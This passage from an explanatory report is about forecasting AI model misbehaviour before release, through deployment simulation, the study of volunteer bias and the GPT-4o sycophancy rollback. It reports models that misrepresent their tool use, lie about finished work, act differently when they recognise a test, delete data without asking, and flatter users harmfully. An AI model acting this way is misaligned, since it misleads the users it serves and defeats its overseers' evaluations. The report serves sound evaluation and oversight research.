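3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. Another model labels each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

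To forecast a change, OpenAI also replays conversations with the old model and compares the two simulated rates, so that errors in the simulation affect both.

This removes several of the obstacles described above. Testing another 235,000 turns takes more computing time but no new messages from volunteers. The turns come from ChatGPT's very large user base, so relatively few of them should come from the same person. Nobody has to report anything, and no user receives a harmful reply from the unreleased model.

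The model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and 99–100% of conventional tests.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be either 15 or 6.7. For harassment by GPT-5.4, the forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 63.4.

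OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real setups, such as in how the model's tools behaved. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI regards this as good news because it can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

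The method looked better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the method was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16.

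A cruder method, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, also did surprisingly well. When Williams and colleagues compared it with their GPT-5.4 forecasts, the simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall on the statistical test they had chosen in advance. The simulation's advantage was again in the categories that changed most, where it was closer for 8 of 11. Developers most need forecasts for those categories, but this pattern also means that a predicted change may be an error in the simulation.

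For GPT-5.6, the median error fell to a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and stayed at 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as lying about finished work. However, these figures come from an easier test. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had really done, which tests the replay but not the forecast for a new model. OpenAI couldn't check the forecasts it made when it released GPT-5.5 because it had changed its system too much since then.

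Outsiders can try a weaker version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Using the replays, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but would be a weak basis for approving a release.

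### What a replay leaves out

The replayed conversations come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API and anything with a file attached, and the GPT-5.6 forecasts excluded conversations with other media, such as images. The replays could therefore miss a common fault if it occurs mainly when people upload photographs.

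OpenAI does not expect the method to measure problems that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the formula at the start of this section gives only about a 10% chance that it appears in a sample of one million.

A *new* kind of problem has to occur more than once to be noticed reliably. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. By the rule of three, finding none would limit the rate to about 0.0004%. They claimed a looser limit of 0.00286%, because they assumed their audit would reliably notice a new problem only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different problems.

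Simulating AI agents is harder, because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original task. OpenAI has another model imitate the responses the agent would get from them. Replays of employees' coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside the company showed a rise of similar size.

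OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later replay of 54,218 such tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Detecting a difference that large takes only about 30,000 tasks per model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. Among the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is some evidence that test awareness doesn't explain the whole difference, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

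The users in a replay also can't respond to what the new model writes. If the new model is slightly more flattering than the old one, a real user might confide more, get a more flattering reply and continue from there, but the replay stops after the first reply. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once they discover what the new model can do.

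OpenAI partly covers longer exchanges with a separate test, in which a simulated user reacts to each reply over a long conversation. On mental health, 99.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed OpenAI's policies, up from 82.0% for GPT-5.5, but on self-harm the figure fell from 86.8% to 85.6%. OpenAI built these conversations around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often users would receive replies that break the policies.

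## How volunteers differ from the later audience

The sample sizes in the previous section apply only if testers use a model the way the public will, and volunteers may not. If few volunteers belong to the group a problem affects, the problem will look rarer in the preview than it is after release.

### How a small group hides a problem

Suppose that a developer sorts users into groups by what they use the model for. The groups make up shares s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on of all users, and a fault affects fractions r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on of the people in them. The rate among all users is then

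r = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

A preview measures the same sum, but with the volunteers' shares in place of the public's.

Suppose a model has a fault that affects 2% of people who use it for emotional support, and nobody else. People who use the model this way make up 10% of the public but only 1% of volunteers. The developer tests the model on 5,000 people.

| | 5,000 random users | 5,000 volunteers |
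|---|---|---|
| People who use the model for emotional support | 500 | 50 |
| Rate of the fault in the whole group | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Expected number of cases | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of seeing no case | About 1 in 24,000 | 36% |

Suppose a fault affects 0.2% of the general audience but only 0.02% of volunteers. The developer would need about 15,000 volunteers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, compared with about 1,500 randomly chosen users. Even with a million volunteers, the developer would still estimate the rate at about 0.02%. If the model then went to 100 million people, the developer would expect the fault to affect 20,000 of them, but it would affect 200,000.

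The example assumes that the fault is equally common among volunteers and other people in the same group. It may not be. Volunteers who turn to a model for comfort may know more about AI than other people who do so, and be quicker to dismiss bad advice. If a group's share is *s* in the public and *v* among volunteers, and its rate is *r* in the public and *q* among volunteers, the group adds this much error to the overall rate:

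vq − sr = (v − s) × r + v × (q − r)

The (v − s) term is the error from having the wrong mix of groups. A developer that knows its audience can often correct this. The (q − r) term is the error from volunteers being unlike other members of their own group. This error is much harder to correct because *r* is the rate the developer is trying to find.

Methods for deciding when to release software can depend on the same assumption. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) estimates the chance that the next user will meet a fault that testing missed. It divides the number of faults that appear in only one report by the total number of reports, so 40 such faults among 500 reports give an estimate of 8%. When many faults have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all. However, the method treats each report as a draw from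 the user population. If all the reports come from volunteers, 8% is the risk for the next volunteer, and the risk for the next ordinary user could be quite different.

### The first users of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and later published data on its early users. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) compared the first names of more than 1.1 million users with lists of typically masculine and feminine names. In the first few months, about 80% of active users whose names they could classify had typically masculine names. By June 2025, this had fallen to 48%.

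The share of users with feminine first names grew slowly and was still only 37% in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's launch, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. First names are a rough measure of gender, but users with feminine names were relatively more likely to ask for practical guidance and help with writing, while those with masculine names were relatively more likely to ask for technical help.

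For what people used ChatGPT for, the data start only in May 2024, about 18 months after launch. An automated classifier sorted roughly 1.1 million messages, and the mix changed a lot within a year:

| Share of messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 53% | 73% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Expressing views or feelings without requesting anything | 8% | 14% |

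Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift away from work came mainly from existing users changing what they did, with little of it due to new kinds of people joining. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, the share of non-work messages rose almost exactly as it did among all users.

Even if a preview's testers are representative of the later audience, their early use may not show how they will eventually use the model, because they have not yet discovered those uses. People who signed up early have also consistently sent more messages than people who signed up later, so a preview's logs come disproportionately from keen users.

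Emotional support, the use in the example above, is hard to measure even in a large audience. Only 1.9% of the messages were about relationships and personal reflection. This does not conflict with the example's 10%, which is a share of people. Zao-Sanders had earlier ranked therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, based on Reddit, Quora and online articles, which Chatterji and colleagues considered unrepresentative. People who write about their use of AI are volunteers too, and someone who got through a divorce with a chatbot's help has more reason to post about it than someone who used it to translate an email.

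But OpenAI's figure may be too low. The sample excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deleted conversations. Intimate conversations are probably more common among the excluded users and chats than in the sample.

### Firefox's beta testers

Comparisons of testers with users go back further in conventional software than in AI. In 2010, Mozilla surveyed people testing version 4 of its Firefox browser and got more than 30,000 responses. *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (Mozilla, 2010) reported that 96% of respondents were male, more than 75% were under 35, and 71% rated their own technical skills as advanced. It concluded that the testers were far from representative of Firefox users. However, only about 7% of testers answered the survey, so the figures describe people who chose both to test the browser and to answer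 questions about themselves. The other 93% may have been more like ordinary users.

Mozilla found no clear difference in start-up time between Firefox users who volunteered performance data and users in general. It had asked users of pre-release versions to share the data, and fewer than 3% agreed. Almost every copy of Firefox also reported its start-up time through a separate system, so Mozilla could compare the two groups directly. Its *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) analysed 1,000 random samples of about 20,000 records each. On average, Firefox started about 2% faster for the volunteers, well within the margin of error.

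The formula explains how both results can be true. If a problem is equally common in every group, the mix of groups does not matter. Start-up time apparently varied little between the kinds of people who volunteered and those who didn't. The same might be true of an AI model's response time, but it would not be true of a fault that depends on what people ask. Mozilla also tested only one of about 200 measurements, so the result may not hold for the rest.

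Early users can also make software look worse than it is. At Mozilla, crash rates tended to spike shortly after a release because of the kinds of people who updated first, which set off many false alarms, according to *Highlights in building data products at Mozilla* (2020). Mozilla's data scientists replaced the crash monitor with one that started from the pattern of previous releases and raised an alert only when the new evidence was strong enough to outweigh it. They also measured the share of users who had any crash separately from the number of crashes per affected user, so that a few people with many crashes would not look like a widespread fault. False alarms became less common after these changes.

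An AI developer could compare complaints about a preview with complaints at the same stage of the previous one. If similar people volunteer each time, much of the bias from relying on volunteers cancels out. The comparison fails when different kinds of people volunteer, for instance because the new model is free or has an ability that attracts a different profession.

### Heavy users in short tests

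Random assignment does not completely solve the problem either, because a short test misses people who rarely use the product. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half are heavy users who visit every day, and the other half each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, so heavy users make up about two-thirds of the sample but half of the population.

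In this example the bias would almost vanish within a week, since more than 99% of the light users would have visited by then. Real products also have users who visit once a month or less. Someone with a 1-in-30 chance of visiting each day has about a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test.

Wang and colleagues worked out how fast the bias shrinks when visiting habits vary continuously from person to person. If a test lasts *k* days and the true average effect is Δ, the bias is approximately

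Δ × f(0) / k

where f(0) measures how many users hardly ever visit. Doubling the length of the test therefore only halves the bias. In a simulation with 1,000 users in each group, every chance of visiting between 0 and 1 was equally likely, which makes f(0) equal to 1. The true effect was 0.333. For a 14-day test the formula predicts a bias of about 0.024, and the average over 100 simulated tests was 0.022, or roughly 7% of the effect.

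They also proposed a correction. If h(k) is the result after *k* days and the bias is some constant *b* divided by *k*, then h(k) = Δ + b/k. A little algebra removes *b*:

k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1) = Δ

The method leaves out each day in turn and averages the results to get h(k − 1) without discarding too much data. In a simulation, this reduced the bias from 0.022 to −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a harder simulation, where the new version had an extra effect that wore off with use, the bias fell only from 0.037 to 0.013. Wang and colleagues report that on real data the correction also brought the results of short tests closer to those of long ones.

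Heavy-user bias adds to the bias from volunteering. Keen users are more likely to hear about a preview, to join it, and to use the model before the preview ends. The correction deals only with the last of these, and it assumes that each person's chance of visiting stays constant. That is unlikely with a new model, since many people use it heavily for a few days and then lose interest.

### Choosing testers differently

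The most direct remedy is to invite users at random instead of waiting for them to apply. The invitations then go to a representative group, but people can still refuse. In the earlier example, if people who use the model for emotional support accepted half as often as everyone else, they would be about 5% of testers instead of 10%. If they accepted one-eleventh as often, they would be 1%, which is no better than an open call for volunteers.

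Refusals also mean that a developer using random invitations must invite far more people than it needs. With an acceptance rate of 3%, slightly above what Mozilla got for its performance data, a cohort of 5,000 would take about 167,000 invitations. But the developer knows who refused, so it can compare how the two groups have used its products in the past. It cannot do this with strangers who join an open preview.

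A developer could avoid having users decline by switching them to the new model without asking. That is reasonable for a small update, but harder to justify for a model whose safety is still in doubt. Deployment simulation avoids the choice between relying on volunteers and switching users without their consent, but it only covers people who share their data.

Quotas set the mix of groups directly. The developer could reserve 500 of the 5,000 places for people who use the model for emotional support, and stop admitting programmers once their places were full. But the developer would need to know which group each applicant belongs to, and people may not want to disclose that they talk to a chatbot about their marriage. Quotas on characteristics that are easier to ask about, such as sex, may produce the right share of each group but fill it with atypical members. If Mozilla had reserved half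 its beta places for women, it would probably have filled many of them with women who were young, highly technical and online for hours a day.

A developer can usually observe which country people are in. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Standard Users* found that the testers and users of a security product were distributed very differently across countries. It advised companies to make sure that testers of international products are culturally representative, and to choose testers more carefully when they have fewer of them. Country matters more for a language model than for most software because it often determines the language people write in.

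Sometimes the volunteers include no one from a group that will later use the product, and the developer has to recruit people from that group. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Standard Users* describes how a software company in the 1990s ran its beta test at a single site. The product became so closely adapted to that site that the company could not sell it to other institutions. The 20 organisations that first received GPT-5.6 were a wider sample, but they were still organisations, and probably few people there used it for companionship.

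Recruiting missing groups is harder than recruiting more people. After its 2010 survey, Mozilla planned to reach out to women, older people and less technical users. According to an email in its planning notes, Mozilla had shown that it could control the size of its test population through press and social media, but not yet its composition. The email recommended relying mainly on size until Mozilla understood composition better. That may have been sensible for finding rare crashes, but not for estimating how common they would be after release.

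### Weighting the results

A developer that already has a lopsided cohort can weight results from under-represented groups more heavily. Each tester's weight is their group's share of the public divided by its share of the cohort. In the example, people who use the model for emotional support get a weight of 10% / 1% = 10, and everyone else gets 90% / 99%, or about 0.91. If one of the 50 emotional-support testers shows the fault, the weighted rate is 10/5,000, or 0.2%, which equals the true rate among the public.

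However, the result still rests on only 50 people. There is a 36% chance that none of them shows the fault, in which case the estimate is zero even after multiplying by ten. There is also a 26% chance that two or more do, which would make the estimate at least twice the true rate. If a group is missing entirely, weighting cannot correct for its absence, because calculating the weight would require dividing by the group's share of the cohort, which is zero.

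Weighting also requires the developer to know each group's share of the later audience, which may not exist yet. If OpenAI had weighted its tests to match ChatGPT's users in early 2023, it would have given users with masculine names 80% of the weight. Figures from other companies may not help much. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but Anthropic's researchers found that it made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The two figures measure different things, but Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences between the products' users.

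Even if the shares are right, volunteers may differ from other people in ways that nobody recorded. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) provides the best test of how much this matters. In December 2022, Microsoft turned on a new Windows feature for two weeks on randomly selected computers. In a second, very similar sample, owners could turn the feature on themselves, and 4.5% did. These volunteers used their computers more, and their habits more often resembled those of highly engaged users. Young and Dillon, who work at Microsoft, estimated the feature's effect from the volunteers and compared that estimate with the result of the random trial.

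The study used two measures of performance, disguised so that the data could be published. On a general measure, a simple comparison of volunteers with everyone else was clearly wrong. After adjustment for recorded differences, all five methods tested agreed with the random trial to within the margin of error.

Adjustment hardly helped on the measure that the feature was designed to change. The volunteer data correctly showed that the feature lowered the measure, but the best estimate was a fall of 54%, compared with 43% in the randomized trial. Something Microsoft had not recorded probably affected both people's decision to opt in and this outcome. A standard check gave no useful warning because it tests whether a hidden difference could explain away the *whole* effect, and this effect was too large for that.

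To make this adjustment, Young and Dillon dropped about a third of the computers without the feature, mostly because their owners were so unlikely to opt in that there were hardly any similar volunteers to compare them with. The successful estimate on the general measure therefore excludes many of the people least like early adopters, whom a developer most needs to know about before a mass release.

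Milli (2021) found worse results when it compared estimates from people who had chosen an option on an online platform with randomised tests of the same option. Even after matching, regression and weighting, the estimates had the wrong sign in all but one case. These methods work only if the data capture why people chose as they did, but a platform usually offers a choice because it cannot tell what each person wants.

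*Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies* (2015) followed 10.5 million eBay users for a year as they chose when to move to new versions of a product. Simple comparisons were "hugely misleading", but a statistical model that drew on repeated releases gave estimates that looked sensible and predicted new data well. Good predictions are weaker evidence than agreement with a randomized trial, since a model can predict what volunteers do without showing how everyone else would react.

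Mozilla has tried a related approach, matching, in which analysts look for testers who resemble ordinary users and ignore the rest. Its project *Finding Firefox Beta Subsets Resembling Release*, last updated in 2021, aimed to find groups of beta users who were representative of people on the finished version, and to use them to forecast a release's behavior before it went out. Matching is attractive when a company has hundreds of thousands of testers and can ignore most of them. But a tester can have the same computer, country and browsing time as an ordinary user and still be more willing to install unfinished software.

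### What volunteers do better

Volunteers are sometimes more likely than the public to encounter a fault. Suppose a fault affects 2% of programmers, who make up 4% of the public but 40% of volunteers. A random sample of 5,000 people would include about 200 programmers and produce four cases on average. A group of 5,000 volunteers would include 2,000 programmers and produce about 40 cases, enough to start looking for a cause. The developer would overestimate the fault's rate among the public by a factor of ten, but would find the fault sooner and understand it better.

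Volunteers may also make up for a poor mix by reporting more of what they see. In the example of emotional support, 5,000 random users would experience about ten cases of the fault and 5,000 volunteers only one. If volunteers were ten times as likely to report a case, the developer would receive the same number of reports from each group. The volunteers' reports would probably also be more useful, because a skilled tester can often reproduce a fault, narrow down its cause and describe it in terms an engineer can use. An ordinary user may notice only that the answer seemed odd, or may not notice the fault at all.

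Mozilla asks people to use Firefox Beta because their crash reports help engineers find problems before the wider public encounters them. The beta also sends usage statistics by default, so testers help even without writing any feedback. These automatic logs don't depend on who bothers to report a problem, but they still cover only people who installed the beta.

According to Mozilla's planning notes, the beta group should be representative of real users and also include early adopters and the developers who would build websites with the new technology, but the writer was not sure how to achieve both. An AI developer with enough users could run two cohorts at once, using volunteers to find and explain faults and a random sample of users to measure how common those faults are.

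## Collecting and weighing testers' reports

A developer with enough suitable testers still has to decide which kinds of feedback to collect and how far to trust each one. Each kind reveals some faults better than others.

| Feedback | Faults it can show | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Answers that obviously fail or annoy the user | Errors the user doesn't notice, and flaws the user enjoys |
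| Choices between two answers | A version that people like less in a single exchange | Harm that builds up over many exchanges |
| Usage figures | Slow or broken features that drive people away | Features that keep people coming back but are bad for them |
| Written reports | Faults nobody expected, often with enough detail to reproduce them | Faults that testers don't recognise or would rather not describe |
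| Interviews | Misunderstandings, and the reasons behind a complaint | Rare faults, since there is only time to interview a few people |
| Hands-on checks by experts | Changes in tone or judgment that no automated test measures | Faults that affect only people unlike the experts |

Microsoft has gathered feedback from the Windows Insider Program, whose volunteers test early versions of Windows. *How Windows Insider Feedback Influences Windows 10 Development* (Sawaya, 2015) reported that volunteers had sent more than 3 million comments through a feedback app in about eight months. The app also showed them 13.5 million short surveys, of which they answered 18.5%.

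Surveys were useful for checking suspicions, such as that of Microsoft's engineers that people might struggle to find the command that made an app fill the screen. The answers confirmed it. A count of clicks might have shown that few people used the command, but not whether they disliked it or had never found it. The engineers moved the command to a button at the top of the window. Most testers liked that, but many complained that it had displaced the familiar buttons next to it, so the engineers moved the button again.

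In their comments, testers also raised matters that Microsoft hadn't asked about. When Microsoft surveyed them about printing, many wrote about PDF files instead, and the engineers gave higher priority to a feature for creating PDFs.

People testing a chatbot may be reluctant to report a bad answer about their debts or health, because doing so means letting a stranger read the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

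In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Ratings and usage figures for the update were favourable, but the company's own experts had warned OpenAI about it. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

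OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how this happened. To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

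The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

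A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while users give the honest answer 6 and the flattering one 9. If users' opinions have weight *w* in the total and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the scores are

honest: 7(1 − w) + 6w = 7 − w

flattering: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

The flattering answer wins once *w* is above 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.3, adding 0.08 doesn't change which answer wins. Adding 0.08 twice raises *w* to 0.46, and the training starts to reward flattery.

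OpenAI then reviewed the finished update in several ways:

1. Automated tests measured its skill at mathematics, programming and conversation, as well as its personality and general usefulness.
2. Experienced employees talked to the model and judged whether it felt helpful and respectful. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests looked mainly at whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, and also at its answers on subjects such as suicide. A failure here could block a launch. Tests for made-up facts and deception mostly tracked progress and did not directly block launches.
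4. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product.

The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the experts' impressions against the test results and launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

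*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and tested a handful of them on users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users excessively.

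The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific objection.

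OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Some replies were much worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a reported case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking "your truth".

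Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and programming. Early testers had liked that version as well. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report their finding that it "seems to better understand the implied intent behind their prompts".

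### When users like the fault

A larger A/B test would not have helped. If 55% of users preferred the new version's answers, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and about 0.3 with 100,000. The larger test would have made OpenAI more certain that users preferred the new version, which was apparently true, but it would not have shown whether the new version was good for them. Selection bias doesn't explain the mistake either, because an A/B test assigns users at random.

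OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan, then lose money on the plan a year later.

Usage figures can mislead in the same way. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. But a developer still can't take rising use as evidence that a new version is good for people.

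Users liked the update in the A/B test but complained about it after release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complaints as coming from OpenAI's most *vocal* users, so most people may have gone on liking it. After the release, people could also compare screenshots and try absurd ideas on the model to see if it would praise them. Someone in an A/B test sees only their own answers and may take the praise at face value.

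### OpenAI's promises

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even if A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on checks, add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to run an opt-in alpha before launch "in some cases".

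Alpha testers would very probably have complained about the April update. The flattery was common, so the number of testers would hardly have mattered. If only 1 in 100 testers had reported it, a group of 1,000 would have sent about ten complaints, and the chance of getting none would have been about 1 in 23,000.

OpenAI had already overruled objections from experienced testers because of the A/B results, so ten complaints from volunteers might not have stopped the launch either. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative signals therefore matters more than the alpha, which only supplies more of those signals.

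Early testers' praise for the March version is a further reason for doubt, though a weak one, because OpenAI chose which comments to publish. Some of the first signs of serious trouble also came as praise. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. If such people had joined an alpha, they would probably have given the model top marks, and someone would have had to read their comments to recognise the warning.

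### What OpenAI has done since

There appears to be no public record of OpenAI running the alpha phase it described. Neither OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 nor Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy that continues to 24 November 2026, shows any sign of one. The closest thing in ChatGPT was a menu of "alpha models" that some users saw in 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models*. The menu offered experimental agents and soon disappeared. OpenAI does not seem to have announced it or asked people to apply.

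OpenAI gives some business customers early access, mainly so that they can control who uses a model. When it released a model for life-science research in October 2026, it left the model off by default in company accounts for a two-week "Admin Preview", during which administrators could decide who would get it. OpenAI also has a setting called Early Model Access for companies and universities. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, neither arrangement applied to GPT-6 Astra at launch. The GPT-5.6 preview could not substitute for an alpha either, because it excluded ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.

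More than 18 months and many releases after OpenAI promised an alpha "in some cases", users have no visible way to volunteer for the kind of test it described. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, because the promise didn't cover every release and the company could have run an alpha confidentially.

The record on the other promises is mixed. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. GPT-5, released that August, was less likely to validate whatever users told it, and outside experts judged it safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for a later update, has a section on performance in cases that users had flagged, which suggests that OpenAI now turns some complaints into tests.

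OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about known limitations. Its notes on a voice update in June 2025 described faults that users might hear, such as sounds resembling advertisements, but its notes on updates to its everyday chat models in February and March 2026 described only improvements.

OpenAI still finds some faults after release. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. In October 2026 it updated GPT-6 for free users to reduce "overly flattering language".

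The commercial pressure behind the original decision remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

### Deleted files in Windows

In 2018, volunteers testing the October 2018 Update of Windows 10 accurately reported a serious fault, but Microsoft did not act on their reports. It released the update on 2 October and paused the release two days later because the update was deleting some people's files.

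Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) traces the fault to a fix for user complaints. Windows lets people redirect a standard folder, such as Documents, to another drive or location. After the previous update, some people who had done this complained about empty duplicate folders, so Microsoft added code to remove them. Combined with another change, the code deleted the original folder even if it still had files in it.

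Microsoft said the fault had caused data loss in 0.01% of installations. At that rate, it would have affected 70,000 of the 700 million devices then running Windows 10 if they had all installed the update. The number might have been lower, since only people who clicked "check for updates" had received the update, and they may have been more likely than most to have moved their folders.

Windows Insiders had reported the file deletions almost three months earlier, according to Neowin's *Has the Windows Insider Program become too big for its own good*. Wccftech's *Does Microsoft Actually Listen to Its Unpaid Windows 10 Testing Community?* cites Computerworld's estimate that up to 1,500 Insiders may have lost files. The test was therefore big enough to reveal this rare fault.

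One explanation for the lack of action is that few people voted for the reports. Testers could "upvote" each other's comments in Microsoft's Feedback Hub app. Neowin wrote that the reports of lost files received only a few votes and ended up below requests for new features and a prettier interface. In 2015, Sawaya had described an algorithm that turned comments with many upvotes into tasks for engineers. Sawaya added that engineers also searched for new and unusual problems, so they could still find a report with few votes.

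Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* offers another explanation from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers did see the reports but mistook them for an older problem. For two years, a few testers a month had reported that an update had deleted their files, when Windows had actually signed them in to a temporary account and the files were safe in their usual one. Microsoft had already added a message explaining this. When testers did lose files, they described the same symptom, so the engineers assumed it had the same cause.

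Both explanations may be partly right. Microsoft published *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) when it re-released the update on 13 November, but did not settle the matter there. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft explains why the October 2018 issue should never have happened* complained that this was not "a real autopsy". OpenAI explained itself better over GPT-4o. Willison (2025) found its first statement thin but compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

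On 9 October 2018, Microsoft began letting Insiders rate the severity of the problems they reported, so that it could spot serious faults even when few people complained. Windows Central predicted that many testers would exaggerate, and Wccftech doubted that they could judge how a fault might affect the rest of the system. These concerns are fair for subtle faults, but testers can judge the severity of an obvious one, such as the loss of their photographs.

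The new rating makes it less likely that a serious report will be overlooked for lack of votes. It would not have prevented the mistake that Windows Central described, because the complaint, "my files have been deleted", was plainly serious and the engineers were wrong about its cause.

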